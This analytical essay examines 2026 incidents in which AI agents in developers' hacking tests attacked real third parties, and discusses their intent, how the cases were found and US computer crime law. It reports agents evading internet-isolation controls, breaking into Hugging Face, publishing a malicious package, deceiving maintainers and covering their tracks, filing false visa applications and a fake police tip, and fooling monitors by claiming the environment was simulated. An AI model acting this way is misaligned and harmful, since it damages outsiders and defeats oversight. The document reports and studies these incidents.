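| Google, with Irregular | To retrieve information from a fictional company | No | No | Three companies | None, according to Google | Apparently Irregular | Not serious enough to announce |
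| AISI | Which networks to attack and which systems to avoid, but not how to use the internet | Yes | No | A public software project, its maintainers and outside services | None identified | AISI's security staff | "Unsanctioned agent behaviour" |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | To use one specified flaw in a practice target | No | Yes | Hugging Face and several other services | Private code and credentials taken, systems rebuilt | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | "An unprecedented cyber incident" |

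None of the outsiders in these cases had agreed to take part. The cases differ in what the agent had permission to do and how it exceeded that permission.

When the names matched, the agent had permission to attack one company and attacked another. A person can make the same mistake by going to the wrong address. The people who choose the name and write the instructions are best placed to prevent it. The mistake excuses the agent only until the agent notices it, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was a real business.

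AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could fetch tools, but they used it against third parties. Blocking unauthorized access would not have stopped them, because this access was authorized. AISI's failure was that it didn't specify what the access was for or monitor how the agents used it. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. That fairly describes what testers used to assume, but an employee who gets a company car doesn't usually need a written warning against using it to commit crimes.

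In the Hugging Face case, the agents had no permission to be on the internet. OpenAI writes that they "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". Getting past a barrier is better evidence of a forbidden purpose than using unrestricted access, because the agent can tell from the barrier that somebody wants it to stay inside. A tester who set up a barrier also has a better excuse than one who didn't, having at least tried to contain the agent, although the earlier warnings weaken that defence for OpenAI.

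The Mythos 5 package on PyPI falls between these types. The model was aiming at its assigned target, but its method could affect anyone who installed the package, so it could harm a company without mistaking that company for the target.

Ranking the incidents by harm gives a different order. The AISI agent lied to real people and tried to cover its tracks, but nobody has found any damage. Anthropic's published reports describe no deception by Opus 4.7, but someone lost an account. The outcomes differed largely because the project's maintainers were careful and the website had weak security. If "attack" is reserved for events that cause damage, the label therefore depends partly on how well the target was defended.

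### Later disclosures

On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed further incidents, this time involving government systems. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times' summary that the agents had tried to gain access to several government websites, filled out visa applications and sent Philadelphia's police a fake tip about a homicide. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department had not processed any of them.

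"Breach" is an odd word for some of this. The visa form was on a public website, and anyone can send the police a tip. The problem was what the agents submitted, and a false report of a killing can waste police time without anyone entering a computer system. In September, Anthropic had announced that a very broad search of its records found no other cases as severe as its four break-ins. The October disclosure does not necessarily contradict that, but it shows how much a search for severe cases can leave out. The agents submitted most of the visa applications in the month after Anthropic's first disclosure, when the company was already tightening its tests.

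Outsiders found other cases. In September researchers reported that OpenAI agents working on a web research task had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Some of them then reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry for software written in Ruby. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems and announced in October that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts, and made hundreds of thousands of data queries.

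Willison tags all of these incidents as accidental cyberattacks. He defines the tag as covering tests of "the cyberattack potential of a model" that went wrong, but the agents on the public wikis were taking a research test, and posting a message on a wiki is hardly a cyberattack. Within two months, even a careful observer like Willison had stretched the label to cover almost anything an agent did to a stranger's website.

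### How the cases came to light

Most of these cases are public because a tester looked for them and chose to publish its findings. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anyone in their systems. OpenAI had learned of its agents' role by comparing findings with Hugging Face, and its announcement prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which alerted other developers. Much of the summer's record therefore exists because one victim, Hugging Face, happened to have good monitoring. AISI is the main exception among the testers, because it detected its case independently.

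Developers did not always publish the cases they knew about. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed its three cases only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months", although Irregular's dates put the delay closer to seven weeks. Google explained that its model had done no harm and had stopped at once. AISI also found no harm in its case, but published it within about a week. If AISI had applied Google's standard, the clearest example so far of an agent deceiving real people might have stayed private.

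Searching is also expensive and unreliable. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and staff came across the records only while gathering material for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that few other developers could afford such a search. Irregular describes a further problem specific to hacking tests, which is that the usual warning signs appear in every run because the logs are full of hacking.

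An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the search. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is therefore most likely to miss the agents that insist most strongly that their environment is simulated.

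For these reasons, the published cases cannot show how often agents reach real targets, or whose models do it most. Anthropic has disclosed more break-ins from its tests than any other developer named here, but it has also described the largest search for them. A developer with nothing to report may run safer tests, or may not have looked. Outside reviewers could help determine which. Anthropic has given METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the known cases, but METR can examine only the records of developers that grant it access.

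## What the agents were trying to do and what they knew

OpenAI called its models' actions "unintended", and Anthropic found "recklessness" in its own models. Both words concern aims and knowledge, and nobody knows whether an AI agent has aims or knowledge in the way a person does. One could avoid such words for software, or define them by what an agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances. Definitions of the second kind, which philosophers call functional, require no view about consciousness.

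### Intention as the reason for an action

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus so that he can get an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, even if he knows that she will die.

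This simple version fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. If he couldn't affect whether one of them died, he would still plant it to kill the other, so he would seem to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if the agent's action couldn't change them, would leave the agent with no reason to prefer that action. The agent is trying to affect everything in that set.

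Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition and apply it to machine learning. They imagine that a different action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If that action would then have been just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In simplified form, let U be how much the agent values a result, π the course it took and π′ a course it could have taken. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

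E[U(π)] ≤ E[U(π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it)]

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. The left side is the expected value of what the agent did, and the right side is the expected value of doing something else and getting Y anyway.

The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it wouldn't bother getting them if they were sure to arrive anyway. Side effects are not intended, even when the agent foresees them. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, he knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Some legal definitions also count side effects that are almost certain. Ward and colleagues call this indirect intent and leave it aside.

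### Entry, harm and foresight in one example

In the earlier example, an agent that cannot reach its practice server breaks into an accounting firm to copy a file called "results". If having the file is worth 10 points to the agent and the effort of breaking in subtracts 1, breaking in earns 9 points, while stopping and reporting the fault earns none. The harm to the firm does not affect the agent's score. The table shows what happens when each outcome is guaranteed even if the agent stops.

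| Guaranteed outcome | Value of stopping | Value of breaking in | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has the file | 10 | 9 | Yes, as its goal |
| The agent is inside the firm's system, where it can copy the file without further effort | 10 | 9 | Yes, as a means |
| The firm's staff lose their weekend | 0 | 9 | No |

The last answer would be the same even if the agent had known about the harm. If it had written in its log that the staff would have to change every password, it would still only have foreseen that harm, not intended it. It would have intended a harm that it caused as a means to its goal, for example by locking the staff out so that nobody could interrupt the copying, even if it bore the firm no ill will.

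Foreseeing harm without intending it is not an excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention, beginning with how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have:

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if the agent acts) − Pr(harm if it takes the alternative))

If breaking in makes a ruined weekend 90% likely and stopping rules it out, δ is 0.9. They reduce this figure if the alternative would have been a much greater burden on the agent. Stopping takes less effort than breaking in, so no reduction applies unless failing the task counts as a burden.

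The probabilities used to assign blame need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings, and they judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. One can judge the people who run a test in the same way. They can be to blame for making an intrusion likely even if they did not want one and never considered the odds.

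### Is this too easy?

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the definition of intention for cases where nobody can inspect an agent's beliefs. An observer arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and checks whether the agent changes what it does. A thermostat does this when it stops heating a room that is already warm. If that is enough for it to intend warmth, the word "intend" is of little use. This objection is most serious for the behavioural version, which Ward and colleagues acknowledge could attribute intention to a very broad range of systems.

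The test worked in one of their experiments with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question, so it had apparently been trying to get the user to call for help. Another result was troubling. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

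Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 shifted its priority from being helpful to being harmless. In that case, it may have intended to teach the user about explosives.

Ward and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that the behavioural test suits a system better the more it resembles a rational agent. They prove that the test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and values if the agent adapts optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A thermostat, which responds to one quantity in one way, is far from meeting this condition. An agent that tries one route after another until it gets its file is closer, though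 Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the condition.

The answer supports a modest claim, such as that an agent entered a system to get a file, but not claims about malice or guilt, which require more than responding flexibly to a goal. The C-4 case also matters for anyone designing experiments on agents, because a sentence meant to change one fact may also remind the agent of a rule.

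### What OpenAI's agents wrote

Wijk and colleagues conducted the fullest outside review of agents' reasoning, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty excerpts of the reasoning word for word, so some of the published evidence is paraphrase.

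Researchers used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted access to or information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work. Solutions or records of earlier attempts were a goal for 89, shared infrastructure or credentials for 66, and helping other agents for 21. The researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully. None of the reported categories involves a wish to damage Hugging Face.

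The records also contain something close to a natural version of the test in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. Many agents already had correct flags when the attack began. If they had wanted only the flags, they could have submitted them and stopped. They therefore wanted a result that would pass the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face to find out how that check worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, but intention depends on what the agent believes.

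One leading coordinator's behaviour fits this account. It hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice targets and sent other agents to look for a link. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

Some agents were trying to do more than raise their own scores. They ran experiments that could ruin their chances at their own tasks so that other agents could learn from the results. One reasoned that planting a script wouldn't help itself but would be altruistic. This behaviour isn't hostile, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the models as attempting to solve the evaluations, because by then some of them were working for a group that nobody at OpenAI had meant to create.

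The evidence of what the agents knew is plainer. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues did not see any agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but did neither because of the ethical risk, although it kept using credentials it had no right to use. Elsewhere, agents considered emailing a researcher to ask for data but decided against it because they were concerned about manipulating a real person.

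This shows that some agents knew they lacked permission, but not how many. To save time, the reviewers searched for signs of such knowledge in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. They have better evidence that the agents seldom held back. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's evidence is harder to interpret because its instructions had told the models that nothing around them was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target as real and continued in four runs. In two of them, Anthropic wrote, the model reasoned that the target company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts for its July report, and an outside review by METR was still under discussion when the report came out.

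Later in the report, Anthropic explains that the model kept going because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. That explanation fits the two runs in which the model wrote that it was assuming this. For the other two, the report describes the model recognizing that the system was real but mentions no such assumption. If the model didn't make that assumption in those runs, its position was close to that of the OpenAI agents that knew their instructions did not cover Hugging Face.

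Early in the run in which it published the malicious software package, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The organizations were genuine and the date was correct. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise and never reconsidered whether the internet was real.

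If that belief was sincere, it weakens the case that Mythos 5 intended or even foresaw harm to anyone. It has much less effect on the case that the model intended to gain entry, because the model wrote the package so that its code would run on other machines and would have had no reason to publish it otherwise. Whether it also intended to enter a stranger's system depends partly on how its intention is described.

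Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meet the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem, where someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track and it stops because it hits a man there. The person who diverted it intended only the hit if the model treats the hit and the death as separate outcomes, but also intended the death if the model treats them as one. A model can likewise treat "entering this machine" and "entering a stranger's machine" as one outcome or two. If they are two, an agent that thinks every machine belongs to the exercise intends to enter this machine but is mistaken about whose it is.

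An agent that makes such a mistake may still be to blame. Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real and dismissed the possibility on weak grounds. Like the lazy doctor, it can be judged by the probability it should have assigned to that possibility. Anthropic wrote that the model went to such lengths to publish the package that its behaviour fell short of ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

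### AISI's "mixed picture"

AISI searched all 122 of its runs with automated tools and had experts read the results. It still could not be certain when the agent that targeted a public software project understood that its actions were real. AISI described its analysis so far as "a mixed picture".

The agent's attempts at concealment are good evidence that it meant to mislead whoever was reading, but they reveal little about whether it thought those readers were real. When people challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. In a person, this would suggest a guilty conscience, but an agent playing the attacker in an exercise would also try to deceive the defenders.

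AISI calls the deception a "by-product" of pursuing the task, the same word OpenAI used for its own models' actions. The word is misleading about the agents' aims, because a by-product is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. The agents invented the reviewer to get the code accepted, and they entered Hugging Face to get information about the scorer. Both actions were steps towards a goal, so on a functional account the agents intended them.

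### Experiments on instructions, difficulty and boundaries

Tests can help explain an agent's behavior by varying the conditions it acts under, whereas a transcript records what it did once, under conditions not chosen for that purpose. The ExploitGym paper reported a relevant test result two months before the intrusion into Hugging Face. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Laurie Voss (2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but only 120 counted because the model had obtained the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned one.

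Voss takes this as a sign that OpenAI, whose staff co-wrote the paper, could have seen the intrusion coming. The result is strong evidence that the agents would switch methods to get the flag, since they dropped the assigned flaw when another one worked. It is weaker evidence that they would attack strangers, because finding a second way into a practice target is a much smaller step than leaving that target to attack someone else's system. A company that hired a human tester might welcome the extra finding.

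The paper also reports a run with OpenAI's normal filters switched on. According to Voss, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88.2% of attempts, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. This helps in judging OpenAI's precautions but not the agent's intention, since a blocked agent may have the same aim as an unblocked one.

OpenAI's own analysis is more informative about the agents' aims. It found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack on Hugging Face as their tasks got harder and as they did more reasoning. We would expect this if they turned to forbidden routes after the permitted one had failed. But more reasoning also gives an agent more chances to find a message board, so the link with reasoning may not reflect a growing willingness to break rules.

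Even the number of impossible tasks is uncertain. The 198 tasks that OpenAI found unsolved make up 22% of the test, while Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% cannot be solved with the assigned flaw. Models may have solved some of those tasks correctly without using the assigned flaw, which would explain part of the gap.

The agents may instead have acquired a habit during training. In one training exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the training that led to the main model. An agent trained this way might probe its surroundings without first working out whether that would help.

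One way to tell whether an agent attacks out of habit or as a means to an end is to give it another way to end its task. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run with an honest way to end the task, the model always took it. At least in that run, the model attacked strangers in order to finish the task.

Instructions also make a difference. OpenAI measured the hundredfold drop by comparing the short, generic instructions it gives research models with those it uses in its products. The instructions in Codex, its coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds. The drop suggests that the models could often tell what was out of bounds when something prompted them to consider it. But OpenAI also changed the surrounding software and describes the experiments as preliminary, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop.

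The C-4 problem also arises in Anthropic's other replays, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The clues may have corrected a false belief that someone had consented, which would make the original attack a mistake of fact. But if the model never held that belief, and the clues only made the rule harder to ignore, the original attack was closer to indifference.

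Anthropic has also measured how often its models cross a deliberately weak boundary. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5, the model responsible for most of AISI's cases, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

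These figures are evidence against the view that the test set-up alone produces such behaviour in any capable model. All three models could exploit the weak sandbox, and one did so about twelve times as often as the others. The figures don't show why the rate fell. The newer models may respect boundaries more, or they may be better at noticing when somebody is checking. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

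### When a model suspects a test everywhere

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers want.

The model was in fact being tested, so the 96% could simply mean that it is good at recognizing tests. To judge that, we need to know how often it suspects a test during real work. If it did so in 5% of real jobs, its suspicion would be a good guide to its situation, and one could reasonably say that a model that intruded during a test had understood where it was. If it did so in 95% of real jobs, we could infer almost nothing from its suspicion. "It thought it was a test" would then be true of nearly everything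 the model did, including an intrusion during a customer's project.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse, depending on what kind of test it has in mind. If it thinks its conduct is being checked, it has a reason to behave well, which would make a rate like 3.1% look better than it should. But a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise has a reason to attack whatever it finds, as Mythos 5 did when it published its package.

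All of this evidence relies heavily on what models write while they work, which can be incomplete. In the same December report, AISI found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore have registered that a target is real without ever mentioning it.

The July agents were probably fairly candid in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of them were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but the agents did not seem interested in disguising their thinking. In the plans that the reviewers read, no agent was trying to fool a human. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged.

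The admissions in these transcripts are better evidence of what the agents knew than the excuses are of what they did not know. Training that rewards finished tasks could favour conclusions that give an agent a reason to continue, such as that the internet is simulated, whether or not they are true. An agent's statement that its user has not authorized an attack deserves more trust, because it gives the agent a reason to stop and does nothing to help it finish the task.

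## United States computer crime law

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits several combinations of unauthorized entry, intent and harm. It does not use the word "attack". When a developer's test agent breaks into a stranger's system, prosecutors can usually prove the entry and the harm easily but have more difficulty proving the developer's intent. During the July intrusion, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its user had authorized only the practice server. That is good evidence of what the agent knew, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a person or a company intended.

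### The elements of the Act

The Act is section 1030 of the federal criminal code, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. Its broadest hacking offence, section 1030(a)(2), is committed when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds the authorization they have, and obtains information as a result. The information can come from any "protected computer", which covers every machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and so in practice almost anything connected to the internet.

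Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* points out that this offence does not require malice, profit or damage. A person commits it by breaking into a stranger's server out of curiosity and reading only one private file.

Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage and comes in three versions. They differ mainly in what the defendant must have intended.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | Mental element for the harm | Harm required | Usual maximum prison term, first offence |
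|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access | None | None, but the defendant must obtain information | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit, to further another crime or tort, or for information worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intent | Damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
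| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Recklessness | Damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | None | Damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health, and damage to ten or more protected computers.

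"Damage" here means only impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Reading a secret file harms its confidentiality, which the definition does not mention. A prosecutor could therefore easily show damage where Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account, but would have more trouble where an agent only read a database. "Loss" is broader and includes a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring its systems.

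Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. Most business victims would need to show at least $5,000 in loss within a year. In the accounting firm example, the staff lost a weekend but the files stayed intact and available. The firm therefore suffered loss but no damage, so none of the three versions of (a)(5) applies. If five people each spent 16 hours on the response, at $70 an hour, the loss would be $5,600 and the firm could sue under (a)(2), provided it could prove the other elements. If only three people did the work, the loss would be $3,360 and the firm could not sue.

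The same subsection bars claims for "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. A victim therefore can't sue under the Act merely because a developer trained its model badly. Running a test carelessly is arguably neither design nor manufacture, so a plaintiff could try to avoid the bar by focusing on the lack of monitoring and the open internet connection. But the plaintiff would still have to prove a violation of the Act, including intentional access. The bar applies only to claims under the Act, so it does not prevent a negligence claim under state law.

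### Intent to enter and intent to harm

Schneier asked how the intrusion into Hugging Face differed from the Morris worm, which he described as another "experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a program that spread between computers by exploiting flaws and guessing passwords. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in the appeal against his conviction, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was and tried not to disrupt the machines. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but it copied itself anyway after every seventh "yes", in case administrators programmed their machines to answer "yes" falsely. Morris underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and many machines crashed. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

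At the time, the Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 in loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The court disagreed because an earlier version of the provision had stated a mental element for both the access and the harm, and Congress had removed the one for harm in 1986. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

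The ruling helps prosecutors when damage was unintended, but the same opinion explains why Congress set a stricter intent requirement for access. In 1986, Congress changed the mental state required by (a)(2) from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

That suggests an answer to Schneier. Morris intended unauthorized entry but not the damage, whereas OpenAI apparently intended neither. Morris designed his worm to enter machines on which he had no account, and he released it onto a live network from MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. He lost control of how fast it copied itself. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into practice machines inside a sandbox, and it lost control of where they went.

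Under *Morris*, a developer cannot escape liability just by showing that software entered the computers. Morris did not choose the individual computers that the worm entered, and he gave it no instructions after releasing it, but he was still guilty.

### Closed gates and public pages

The Supreme Court's main ruling on authorization is *Van Buren v. United States*, decided 6–3 in June 2021 (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a government database that his department allowed him to use only for work. The Court held that, despite his improper purpose, he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database.

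*The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) explains that, under the resulting test, a person violates the Act by getting past a gate that is closed to them, whether it protects a whole computer or only some folders on it. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, thinks the best sign of a closed gate is a login that checks the user's identity. But the Court left open whether a limit found only in a contract or a policy can also count as a closed gate.

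The following year, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorization. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that the trial court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. An owner can therefore have a good contract claim against conduct that is not hacking under the Act.

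These cases help classify the events of 2026. Hugging Face's production servers were restricted, and an exposed password did not authorize access to them. Using the public visa form and Philadelphia's police tip line was probably not unauthorized access. The application on Modal falls between these examples because it required no password. *Morris* suggests that taking over the application was unauthorized. Morris was allowed to send mail through the network's mail program, but the court held that exploiting a hole in the program was unrelated to its intended function.

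Kerr noted in an earlier law review article that most unauthorized access statutes require the defendant to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized. A human tester who sincerely thought a stranger's server was part of the exercise would lack that awareness, but one who knew whose server it was and thought the law allowed the entry would have it. Just Security explains that acting "knowingly" usually means knowing the relevant facts, not knowing that the act is illegal.

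### Amazon v. Perplexity

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reported on 3 August 2026 that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The next day, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, its first case on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it decided the case on the question of access and did not address intent.

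Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon objected to the Assistant using customers' accounts, tried to block it and demanded by letter that Perplexity stop. In March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of those accounts. She relied on an older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which users' consent was not enough to authorize access after Facebook had withdrawn its own consent.

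The Ninth Circuit lifted the order because it concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed it at all. The conclusion rested on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the page. Only the browser exchanges data directly with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

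Amazon could not treat the Assistant itself as the intruder either. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean people and organizations. It concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity.

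The decision is narrow and came at an early stage of the case. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss. The court left tort claims open and said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result could change if a company controlled its agent more closely or its servers contacted the website directly. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosted McCarthy's post on his blog, complains in a comment there that developers now face an "undefined and currently invisible line". The Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to revisit the ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

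### Why a developer's own test is different

The facts that protected Perplexity are missing when a developer tests its own agent. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, supports the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. OpenAI was the only operator in its test, so if the agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it. The company supplied the model, chose the task and ran the agents' commands on its own virtual computers.

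A court would be unlikely to accept a defense from OpenAI that its agents worked partly through other people's systems and so did not always contact Hugging Face directly. The same defense would protect human hackers who route their traffic through computers they have taken over.

Perplexity's users also had some permission to pass on, because they had Amazon accounts and were allowed to shop there, whereas OpenAI had no permission to enter Hugging Face's production system.

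A developer that only supplies a model to an outside tester is in a better position. In its July tests, AISI set the task and ran the sandbox, so its role resembles that of Perplexity's user, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's roles were closer to Perplexity's. Irregular's exercises are harder to classify because published accounts differ on who was responsible for the internet connection.

Most of the elements look provable in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had not authorized the entry, and the agents obtained code, credentials and data. Hugging Face's repairs and forensic work very probably cost more than $5,000. The agents also arguably caused damage by changing a private code repository. The remaining question is whether OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorization.

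Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, divides such cases into three scenarios. In the first, a user with plain intent tells an agent to hack somebody. In the second, the user gives a vague instruction and the intrusion is a foreseeable result. In the third, the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, and criminal intent is very hard to prove. The 2026 tests don't fit neatly into any of these scenarios, because the testers told their agents to hack but intended a different target from the one the agents hacked.

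Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Other lawyers think a case is possible, but it would have to connect the agents' deliberate entry with the intent of somebody at the company. Lawyers could attempt this in three main ways.

### Treating the agent's purpose as the company's

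One approach is to treat the agent like an employee. American courts can hold a company criminally liable for an employee's crime if it was committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, sometimes even if the employee broke company rules. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied this idea to OpenAI at a Senate hearing around the start of October. Johnson reports that Ohm said replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

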